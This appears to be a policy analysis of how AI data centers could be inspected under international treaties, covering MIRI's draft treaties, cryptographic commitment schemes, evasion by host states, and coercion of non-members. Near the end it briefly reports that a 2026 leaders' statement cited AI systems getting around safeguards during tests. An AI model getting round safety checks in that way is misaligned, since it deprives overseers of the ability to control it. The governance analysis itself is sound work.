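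An inspector can also trace the cables. Chips that train a large model together have to exchange far more data than inference usually requires. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that wants governments to halt the development of AI far smarter than humans, therefore suggests limiting the bandwidth between chips (MIRI's *Summary* of a 2024 paper on verification). An inspector could confirm the limit during a visit, but staff could lay new cables afterwards. The limit would also lose much of its value if companies learned to split training efficiently among distant sites, which Harack and colleagues assume they will.

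Inspectors who visit a data center can learn almost nothing about what its chips have computed, because the racks look much the same whatever the chips are doing. The same chips can train "medical models and cyberweapons", according to *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?*, a June 2026 proposal by Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari from Uppsala University's center for disarmament research. Wasil and colleagues propose that chips keep activity logs for inspectors to read, but acknowledge that a host could falsify the logs. Power use and network traffic also offer clues, though a host that knows what inspectors measure can try to imitate innocent work.

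Occasional visits would also be too slow. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI's most detailed draft treaty, would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations. They calculate that 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips would need about two years to perform that many:

- 16 chips × 730 days = 11,680 chip-days;
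- 11,680 chip-days ÷ 100,000 chips = 0.117 days, or about 2.8 hours.

The operator of a site with 100,000 such chips could therefore break the rule in an afternoon and go back to serving customers by evening. Even weekly inspections would probably miss the violation.

### What a host could hide in five days

Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a host can lawfully delay a challenge inspection of an undeclared site for up to five days. Suppose the same rule applied to a data center where a company had just trained a forbidden model. The weights fill a file of one terabyte, or 8,000 gigabits, and the building has a connection that carries 10 gigabits a second:

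- time to copy the file: 8,000 ÷ 10 = 800 seconds, or about 13 minutes;
- copies the company could send in five days: 432,000 seconds ÷ 800 = 540.

The company needs only one copy. It could send the file abroad, erase the original and wipe the logs before the inspectors had packed.

The hardware is much harder to remove. If a full rack weighs about 1.36 metric tons:

- 100,000 chips ÷ 72 per rack = 1,389 racks;
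- 1,389 racks × 1.36 tons = 1,889 tons.

Moving the racks would take about 100 truckloads, at 14 racks per truck. Doing this in five days is barely possible, since workers would have to disconnect a rack from its power and cooling every five minutes, day and night. Satellites would probably spot the trucks, and the government would have to explain why an empty hall had a power supply large enough for a town.

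Shorter notice hardly changes this. The company could send the file 108 times with 24 hours' warning and four times with one hour. Unlike a vessel that has held nerve agent, a chip retains no trace of a training run after it ends. Evidence of what the chip did therefore has to be recorded before anyone asks for an inspection and kept where the host cannot reach it.

The hardware itself may also become easier to hide. Ho and colleagues (December 2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated that AI algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. At that rate, the number of chips needed for a fixed level of capability falls 36-fold in two years. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate of threefold a year, which gives a ninefold fall:

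| | Chips | Racks | Weight | Truckloads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 100,000 | 1,389 | 1,889 tons | 100 |
| In two years, at threefold a year | 11,111 | 155 | 211 tons | 12 |
| In two years, at sixfold a year | 2,778 | 39 | 53 tons | 3 |

Three trucks could leave in one night. Scher and colleagues think that intelligence agencies can easily find a site with 100,000 chips and can probably find one with 10,000, but they are unsure about 1,000. At the faster rate, a project that is impossible to hide today could, within two years, need so few chips that agencies might not find it. These figures are for matching today's capability, and the most advanced models might still need huge sites. But a treaty meant to keep a given capability out of reach would have to lower its chip limits every year or slow the research that makes algorithms more efficient. The MIRI draft would ban much of that research.

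### Records that a host cannot rewrite

Harack and colleagues propose a system that would create evidence while the chips are working. It depends on cryptographic commitments, which are short strings of characters calculated from a piece of data. A string does not reveal the data, but anyone who later receives the data can check that it matches. Altering the data would produce a different string. One version of the system would work like this:

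1. Both sides inspect the host's data center and confirm that all traffic between its main groups of chips passes through special monitoring devices.
2. The devices calculate commitments for the traffic and send them to the other side. The host keeps the data.
3. Later, the host sends the data in encrypted form to a second data center, preferably in a neutral country, which both sides have inspected and guard together.
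4. Computers there check the data against the commitments and run tests that both sides have approved, for instance on whether a training run exceeded the limit.
5. Both sides learn the results, and the computers delete the data.

Five days' warning would not help a cheating host much under this system. It could erase its records, but not the commitments that the other side already held, and it would then have no records to match them. However, an honest host that lost records in a fire or a software failure would be unable to prove its innocence, as Iraq was after 1991.

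The system would still need human inspectors, most of all at the start. Afterward they would return for random checks and repairs. Repairs would be difficult to supervise because AI chips often fail and operators like to replace them quickly, but the host could tamper with the machine if no inspector watched the replacement.

Harack and colleagues think that engineers could build and install the monitoring devices in as little as several months, and that the whole system could work after a few years of serious effort. The jointly guarded data center may be the hardest part. It would hold both sides' secrets, and Harack and colleagues know of no civilian AI data center that could withstand a sustained attack by a state with strong hacking abilities. They say the future of AI verification depends heavily on whether such a facility can be built.

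The system also cannot by itself check AI models that use the internet while they work, because a model could send or receive data that the tests do not cover. This is a large gap, since many AI systems now routinely search websites and operate other software.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a simpler approach, monitoring only the link between a group of chips and the outside world. American inspectors did something similar for thirteen years at a Soviet missile factory in Votkinsk, where they lived beside the plant and checked every truck that left. But a missile has to leave the factory to be useful, whereas a company can train and run a model in the same building. So besides recording the data going in and out, inspectors would have to rerun some of the declared work on computers they trusted, to see whether it gave the same results.

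*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) considers physical inspections feasible today, but cites a study that found the strictest level of auditing "not yet technically and organizationally feasible". At that level, inspectors would combine short-notice visits with continuous monitoring and would take sample chips apart.

### Who could order a surprise visit

Monitoring devices work only at sites that inspectors know about. To look for hidden ones, MIRI's earlier draft treaty includes challenge inspections modeled on those of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The draft is on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by two of the institute's researchers. It has four main rules:

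- A majority of the treaty's executive council must approve the inspection.
- The host must grant access within 24 hours, and in the meantime officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site.
- Both the host and the state that asked for the inspection must approve the inspectors.
- No country has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year, unless the council changes the limit.

The right to search people would improve on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but it would not stop files from leaving by cable. The host's right to approve inspectors is riskier, because Iraq's objections to American and British inspectors in 1998 would have been lawful under MIRI's draft. The draft tries to prevent last-minute arguments by having the inspectorate keep lists of people whom governments have already approved.

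Scher and colleagues kept most of these rules in their later version but changed who approves a challenge inspection. The executive council would at first consist of only the United States and China, and both would have to approve each one. Either country could therefore block an inspection of itself, which the Chemical Weapons Convention does not allow. The 24-hour limit would start only when the council calls for the inspection. If the United States asked to see a site in China, Chinese officials would hear about it in the council first and could take as long as they liked to consider it.

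The authors have a practical reason for this arrangement, since neither government is likely to join a treaty that lets others order inspectors into its territory. They also rely much less on surprise visits than the Chemical Weapons Convention does. Their treaty would require governments to:

- place every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost around $500,000 in 2025, in a declared facility;
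- register the location and type of these chips within 120 days, with serial numbers where possible, and update the register every 90 days;
- give 14 days' notice before moving any AI chips;
- accept continuous checks on how the chips are used, which could include resident inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network traffic.

If the treaty's technical staff decided they could not verify what a facility's chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off. This may be the draft's best idea. In Iraq, doubts about missing records led to years of argument, while under this treaty the host would immediately lose the use of its chips. But MIRI's *Summary* of the treaty says that members of the executive council could veto the technical staff's decisions, so the two countries with the most advanced AI could presumably keep their chips running.

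Andersson Sundén and colleagues want inspections that do not depend on an accuser. They studied 99 verification mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties and argue that challenge inspections go unused when a violator has a powerful protector. Under their proposal, a global network would monitor electricity grids, chip exports and the use of cloud computing services. An unusual pattern would automatically trigger an inspection, so no government would have to reveal its sources or risk retaliation by making an accusation.

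An automatic trigger has to be very accurate, though. Suppose the network tests 500 data centers every week and wrongly raises an alarm in one test out of a thousand. That would give 500 × 52 × 0.001 = 26 false alarms a year. If most of the data centers were in one country, false alarms alone could use up MIRI's limit of 20 inspections. Raising the threshold for an alarm would reduce the false alarms but miss more violations, and governments would argue about where to set it instead of about accusations. A hidden data center with its own power plant might not show up in the grid data.

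The network's operators would also have to keep revising the threshold. According to the Uppsala paper, the inspection rules for chemical weapons have barely changed since 1997 because the weapons have not changed much either, whereas AI capabilities change every 6 to 24 months.

### The secrets inside

Harack and colleagues think an inspector who only walks through a data center is very unlikely to learn anything highly sensitive. The inspector would see the layout, the machines and the connections, which the inspection is meant to examine. This seems right if the inspector only wants to count chips and trace cables, but the serious risks come from trying to find out what the chips have computed.

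A company's model weights are its most valuable secret. Anyone who copies the file has the model without paying to train it, and a terabyte of weights fits on a portable drive. But weights are fairly easy to protect during a visit, because inspectors can't memorize a trillion numbers. Under managed access rules like those in the Chemical Weapons Convention, the host could turn off screens, keep inspectors away from working computers and ban electronic devices it had not checked.

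Training methods are harder to protect because a good idea may take only a few sentences to explain, and nobody can make an inspector forget it. An inspector who had seen one company's methods would be worth a lot to another company. Inspectors at the IAEA and the OPCW earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while leading AI companies may pay senior engineers $500,000 to $3 million.

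Harack and colleagues suggest that human inspectors could examine such material in a closed facility and report only whether it complied with the rules. The inspectors might then be banned from working for AI companies for several years. In extreme cases they might have to live and work in isolation for years, which Harack and colleagues admit would be unworkable in most situations.

An inspection could also expose customers' secrets, because the records of a data center that runs AI models contain people's private questions, company documents and possibly government work. Even from outside the computers, someone who measures a chip's power use a thousand times a second can sometimes extract data from the chip. Measuring total power use over longer periods does not pose the same danger, so inspectors could agree to collect only those totals, though they would then learn less about what the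 chips were doing.

Managed access works well for counting chips and tracing cables, because a host can cover its secrets and leave the hardware in view. A chemical plant can likewise hide its recipe for a medicine and still let inspectors test a pipe for nerve agent. But managed access works badly for checking computations, because inspectors would need to examine the same code, data and results that the host wants to hide. If the host hides them, it would have to offer some other proof, and the automated tests that Harack and colleagues propose are the most promising candidate so far.

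The monitoring equipment could also be used for spying. American technicians reportedly hid antennas in the relay for UNSCOM's cameras, and any host would worry about something similar in a device that handles all its network traffic. Nobody can fully examine the most advanced chips without destroying them. Harack and colleagues therefore want both sides to build the monitoring devices together using older, simpler chips. Alternatively, each side could install its own device and check that the two produce the same commitments.

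Finally, inspections show other governments where the chips are. Scher and colleagues count this as an advantage, because chips concentrated in known places are easier to disable if a government breaks the treaty. A government that watched the United States and Israel bomb Iran's declared nuclear sites may consider it a disadvantage, especially if its armed forces depend on those chips.

Harack and colleagues offer a speculative solution for military users. Both sides would inspect a small data center built into a shipping container, and the host would then move it to a secret location while sealed sensors kept reporting that nobody had opened it. The other side might still be able to locate the container by setting off an electromagnetic pulse or a small earthquake and timing when the sensors reacted.

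Scher and colleagues would instead give foreign inspectors less physical access to sensitive facilities and rely more on automatic monitoring there. Governments would probably insist on this exception, but it would give a government planning to cheat a strong reason to put its secret project in one of those facilities.

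## Inspecting data centers in states that have not joined an agreement

Chip registers, monitoring devices and challenge inspections all depend on a government having signed a treaty. A government that has not signed can lawfully keep inspectors out, since a treaty creates no duties for non-members and no rule of customary law obliges a state to open a data center. It can also lawfully train any AI model it likes.

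MIRI's researchers think states that stay outside the treaty could defeat it entirely, because they believe one superintelligent AI built anywhere could kill everyone. In a post on the forum LessWrong, the MIRI Technical Governance Team also describes less severe damage. Leading researchers could move to a non-member state, and member states could secretly do banned research there. Companies outside the treaty would avoid the costs of complying and could undercut competitors in other countries, who would then lobby their own governments not to join.

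### How MIRI's drafts treat non-members

MIRI's two draft treaties deal with non-members in much the same way, starting by cutting off their supplies. The earlier is *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, on the If Anyone Builds It website, and the later is by Scher and colleagues. Under the earlier draft, the inspectorate would normally approve sales of AI chips between members and refuse sales to non-members. Members would also need permission to sell non-members any other chip made with 28-nanometer technology or better, which includes the main processor of nearly every recent phone and laptop.

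The Technical Governance Team expects this to work because few companies make the necessary parts. American companies design most AI chips, Taiwan's TSMC manufactures almost all of them, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Chips also wear out, so a non-member's stock would shrink.

That helps only if the stock shrinks faster than AI algorithms improve. Suppose a non-member has 100,000 chips and loses 10 percent of them each year. After two years it has 81,000. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, those chips can do the work of 81,000 × 9 = 729,000 chips running today's algorithms. Efficiency gains of about 11 percent a year would cancel out the losses. The team thinks a country with few chips would need many years to catch up through better algorithms. That is plausible, because testing new algorithms also takes chips, but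 a country that starts with 100,000 has enough to run those tests.

The drafts encourage, but do not require, members to watch non-members from outside, using satellites, intercepted communications and other national technical means. If members found "credible evidence" that a state was trying to build superintelligence, they would normally begin with sanctions, frozen assets, visa bans and an appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage the project's computers, seize its chips or bomb the facility, and in an emergency they could skip the earlier steps. Any member could decide on its own to attack. The treaty's executive council would review the attack but would not have to approve it in advance.

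Under both drafts, members would assume that anyone who exceeds the training limits without permission is trying to build superintelligence. The main limit is 10²⁴ operations, and Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about four times that many. A non-member that repeated this training run to make a customer-service chatbot would become a possible target, though its attackers would still have to show that force was necessary and proportionate.

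The drafts provide for watching a non-member and for attacking it, but not for inspecting it before an attack. Their challenge inspections are designed for members. The executive council may ask a non-member for information, but it has no procedure for sending inspectors to check the answer. Inspectors have a role only once an attack is under way, because members must stop it when the inspectorate certifies that the forbidden work has ceased. A non-member might therefore admit inspectors for the first time while under attack, in order to end it.

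Scher and colleagues argue that a treaty should mention force openly, because the threat deters better when everyone knows what would trigger it. Written rules can also limit how force is used. Their draft forbids attackers to seize territory or overthrow a government, and requires them to announce what would make them stop. Iraq was never given terms this clear. Members can promise one another not to treat such an attack as aggression, but a target outside the treaty has made no such promise, and the UN Charter's limits on the use of force still apply.

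The precedents they cite, the bombing of Iraq in December 1998 and of Iran in June 2025, are also discouraging. Iraq then admitted no UN weapons inspectors under the Security Council's disarmament resolutions for almost four years, and Iran kept inspectors out of the bombed plants.

A member may leave the treaty on 12 months' notice. During that year it must hand over or disable all its large groups of AI chips and its advanced chip-making equipment, and afterwards other members may still attack it if it tries to build superintelligence. In effect, the treaty's limits would still apply to a government that left. Scher and colleagues point to North Korea, which the Security Council sanctioned in 2006 even though it had left the nuclear treaty. However, those sanctions rested on the Council's authority over all UN members, which a new AI treaty would lack, and North Korea kept its nuclear weapons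 despite them.

### Benefits for joining

The mildest way to get inspectors into a non-member's data centers is to persuade its government to join. The Technical Governance Team proposes offering new members the use of the coalition's computers for socially beneficial work, with technical help and cost-sharing for poorer countries. Membership would probably give inspectors the broadest and most lasting access, because a new member accepts all the treaty's inspections.

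Some governments would welcome such an offer. At an AI safety summit in Barbados in November 2026, participants proposed shared regional pools of AI chips to give countries a basic level of computing power, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). But Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, said every country should be able to build, test and use AI on its own terms. That would be difficult on computers that the United States and China controlled.

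A government can also admit inspectors without joining. Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but few governments recognize it as a state, which keeps it out of most treaties. The IAEA still inspects its nuclear facilities under a three-way agreement with Taiwan and the United States, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI. But Taiwan is an easy case because it depends heavily on American support. Benefits are least likely to persuade a government to join if it wants the most powerful AI for its armed forces, since joining would mean giving that up.

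### Chip sales with site checks

A country that sells chips can make inspections a condition of the sale. The United States already does something similar for sensitive exports through end-use checks, in which American officials visit a foreign buyer to check whether the goods are where they should be and are being used for the declared purpose. The officials have no right to enter without the host government's consent.

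In October 2022 the US Commerce Department gave host governments a stronger reason to agree to checks. If a government prevented a check for 60 days, the department would put the buyer on its Unverified List, which makes American goods harder to import. After another 60 days it would begin moving the buyer to the Entity List, which cuts a company off from much American technology. China had been holding up checks, but by December American officials had completed enough to take about 25 Chinese companies off the Unverified List. Russia still refused checks, and the department added nine Russian companies to the Entity List.

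China was still buying a great deal of American technology, while Russia had lost most of that trade after invading Ukraine in February 2022. This suggests that threatening to cut off supplies works best on a government that still expects to receive them, though the comparison is rough because the two governments differed in many other ways.

An end-use check can establish where chips are on the day of the visit. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Hendrycks (an AI safety researcher), Schmidt (a former head of Google) and Wang (the founder of an AI data company), describes a hypothetical buyer in Singapore that imports chips under a valid license and then secretly sends them to China. It recommends more officers to make checks and tamper-evident cameras to show that the chips have not moved. Cameras would not show what the chips were computing. To learn that, the seller would have to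 insist on monitoring devices before shipping the chips.

This leverage weakens once a buyer has enough chips or finds another supplier. China is trying to replicate every step of making advanced chips. Progress has been slow, but if China succeeds, its customers could ignore American conditions.

### An order from the Security Council

If a state outside the agreement rejects every offer, only the Security Council can lawfully order it to admit inspectors. If the Council found that an AI project threatened the peace, it could demand access as broad as it demanded from Iraq in 2002.

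The Council has also made rules for countries that had done nothing wrong. In 2004 it ordered all states, including those that had not joined the relevant treaties, to pass laws to keep weapons of mass destruction away from terrorists. It could use the same power to make every country register its AI chips, although registration is much easier to accept than admitting inspectors.

The United States and China, where most advanced AI development takes place, can veto such orders against themselves, and any permanent member can veto them to protect another country. Most other countries with many advanced chips rely on the United States, China or both for trade and technology. The two governments can therefore pressure these countries, but they also have a reason to shield them from the Council.

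If the United States and China agreed on an AI treaty, the UN Security Council could act against third countries much more easily, though Britain, France or Russia could still use a veto. An agreement would not necessarily open American or Chinese sites to inspectors, because Scher and colleagues' draft would let each government block inspections of itself. Under MIRI's earlier draft, a simple majority of a 15-member executive council could send inspectors to any country in the treaty. The Security Council's five permanent members would all sit on this executive council, but none would have a veto. It would be hard to persuade the United States and China to join a treaty under which other countries could outvote them.

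### Threatened force

Syria declared its chemical weapons and admitted inspectors in 2013 after an American military threat, and Iraq opened its palaces to inspectors in 2002 as an invasion force gathered. A similar threat might get inspectors into a known data center within days, and would probably work well for counting or removing chips. It would help much less with a copied file or a small site that nobody had found.

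Hendrycks and colleagues want to use threats in this way. They expect rival powers to sabotage any AI project that seems likely to give one country dominance or to escape its control. They call the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff of the Cold War. In their view, the threat of sabotage gives governments leverage to demand inspections, which could distinguish a dangerous project from a data center that serves ordinary customers.

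Secret sabotage makes the assurance dilemma worse. The target has to believe that attacks will stop if it complies, but Hendrycks and colleagues recommend cyberattacks partly because training runs often go wrong on their own, which hides the attacker's role. If a government admitted inspectors and its next three training runs failed, it could not tell whether it was unlucky or still under attack, and its rivals could not prove that they had stopped.

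A threat to bomb is easier to withdraw, since everyone can see whether bombing is taking place. But without the Council's approval the threat is probably unlawful, and against a country with nuclear weapons it could start a catastrophic war. It also makes honest inspections more dangerous for the host, because an inspector who checks how much power a site uses will learn where its cooling systems and nearby power plants are, and Hendrycks and colleagues list both as possible targets.

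### Strikes without inspection

Without inspectors, a government that fears a rival's data center has to decide from espionage and satellite pictures whether to attack it. Hendrycks and colleagues describe responses that escalate from spying to hidden sabotage, open cyberattacks and finally missiles. They doubt that missiles would be necessary, but note that a data center above ground has no defense against the fastest ones. Building underground would take three to five times as long as building above ground.

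An example with invented numbers shows what inspections might prevent. Suppose governments suspect ten data centers, two of which are running forbidden projects, and bomb every site they still believe is guilty after any inspections. If inspectors are involved, they wrongly accuse 5 percent of innocent sites.

| What happens before the bombing | Innocent sites bombed | Forbidden projects missed |
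|---|---|---|
| No inspection | 8 | 0 |
| One visit, which exposes 30 percent of forbidden projects | 8 × 0.05 = 0.4 | 2 × 0.7 = 1.4 |
| Monitoring since the site opened, which exposes 90 percent | 8 × 0.05 = 0.4 | 2 × 0.1 = 0.2 |

A single visit spares nearly all the innocent sites from strikes but misses most of the forbidden projects, because chips keep no record of past computations. Inspections could reliably replace strikes only if a non-member accepted permanent monitoring before anyone accused it of anything. The zero in the top row also overstates how well bombing works, since a company could have sent a finished model abroad before the missiles arrived.

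Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that an AI system could inspect the code at a data center and report only whether the center was following the rules. This might protect secrets better than a human inspector, who would remember what he had seen. They call the idea speculative. Both sides would also have to trust the AI system.

### What inspections would cost in sovereignty

MIRI's drafts give a good idea of what an inspected state would lose. A state that joined would accept these losses in exchange for the treaty's benefits, but a non-member inspected under threat might bear most of them without any say in the rules.

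- **Entry:** Foreign officials could enter suspected sites at a day's notice and might be stationed permanently at large declared ones.
- **Data:** Before a monitored training run, the operator would have to submit its code and let inspectors examine its data. It would also have to provide copies of the model on request.
- **Immunity:** Inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention are immune from arrest and prosecution in the host country, and AI inspectors would probably want the same protection. A host that caught one stealing a training method could expel him, but could put him on trial only if the inspectorate waived his immunity.
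- **Control of industry:** Companies would need approval for any training run above 10²² operations, which 16 of NVIDIA's H100 chips could complete in about a week. The inspectorate could also order a run to stop.

Scher and colleagues' draft goes further and would require both American and Chinese inspectors to approve each monitored run in writing, wherever it took place. Companies could use only techniques on an approved list. The treaty's technical staff would pass everything they learned to the United States and China. This is more honest than what happened in Iraq, where American officials hid some of their eavesdropping from UNSCOM. But an Indian or Brazilian company would know that two foreign governments could see its declarations and inspection results.

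Governments could also misuse the system at home. Scher and colleagues concede that gathering chips in a few places and tracking researchers could help an authoritarian government. They think the danger would be greater without a treaty, because as few as one to ten people might control the first superintelligence. They are probably right if superintelligence is coming soon, but otherwise the treaty would have created the surveillance for little benefit.

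### A ban for everyone or one privileged project

Other governments are more likely to see an inspection as legitimate if a broad body authorized it, the inspectors' own countries follow the same rules, and the pressure stops when the target complies. The main proposals do very differently on these tests:

| Arrangement | Who authorizes inspections | Same rules for the inspectors' states? | Does compliance end the pressure? |
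|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's earlier draft | A majority of a 15-member council | Yes | Attacks must stop, but non-members still cannot buy AI chips |
| Draft by Scher and colleagues | The United States and China together | Same training limits, but each can block inspections of itself | As above |
| Security Council order | Nine of 15 members, with no veto | Not necessarily | Only if the order provides for it and no permanent member blocks relief |
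| One country's project that inspects its rivals | That country | No | No, because the project continues |

A universal ban gives a rival a reason to comply, because inspections also protect it from everyone else's superintelligence. A country that inspected others while continuing its own project would offer no such protection. Its rivals would fall further behind the longer they complied, and they would have more to fear from it. Hendrycks and colleagues make a similar case against the "Manhattan Project" for superintelligence proposed by a US congressional commission. They expect China would try to disable the project before it succeeded.

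Promising to share the technology later might not help either. In 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic bombs once an international authority controlled nuclear energy everywhere. The Soviet Union objected that it would have to accept controls while the Americans still had their bombs, and the plan failed.

Countries do sometimes accept unequal rules, however. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty has 191 members, though it lets only five of them keep nuclear weapons. But it promises the others peaceful nuclear technology and commits the five to negotiate on disarmament, and joining did not mean letting one of the five build a new weapon it could use to dominate every other country.

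### The best cases for and against coercion

The best argument for coercion is that a government's decision is not purely domestic if it risks killing people in every country. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38 percent of AI researchers saw at least a 10 percent chance that advanced AI would lead to an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction. If they are right, respecting one government's refusal would expose billions of people to a risk they never agreed to. Governments that believed this would probably act, and forcing a country to admit inspectors would be better than bombing it on suspicion alone.

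The case against coercion is that governments would act on a disputed danger with poor evidence. The same survey implies that most of the researchers put the chance below 10 percent. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons that Iraq no longer had, and a forbidden training run is much harder to prove than a stockpile of gas shells. Under MIRI's drafts, one frightened or ambitious government could attack on its own judgment. The threat of attack would also encourage other countries to hide their data centers or build them inside military bases. A war between nuclear powers could itself kill hundreds of millions of people.

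Both arguments have force, but the case for coercion is much stronger for withholding chips than for bombing. Governments can resume chip sales within weeks if their suspicions prove wrong, whereas a mistaken air strike kills people and will probably end inspections. If the danger were imminent, withholding chips would be too slow, and deciding whether to bomb would be much harder.

### Diplomatic support in 2026

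Governments took more interest in international oversight of AI in 2026, but they are still far from allowing forced inspections. In September the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models and raised the possibility of an international oversight body, according to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026). Their statement, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), cited recent cases of AI systems getting around safeguards during tests.

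The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) followed on 9 November. Its signatories promised a common framework for evaluating advanced models and managing their risks, and called for quick progress on verification. Six countries and ten companies signed, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, but the United States and China did not. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* that the text set no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the French safety group CeSIA complained it was too weak.

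Two weeks later in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. He suggested starting with safety measures, a testing regime and basic requirements for oversight (The Express Tribune's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026)). The next day he told the Security Council that countries needed common methods to evaluate and verify risks (Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026)).

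These initiatives show support for testing AI models, which a government can allow without giving foreign officials a right to enter its data centers. The United States has so far preferred a different approach. In September, leading technology executives convened by President Trump signed an agreement that The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026) describes as mainly self-regulation. Guterres's deadline is November 2027, but negotiators took more than eight years to turn the American draft of the Chemical Weapons Convention into a final text.
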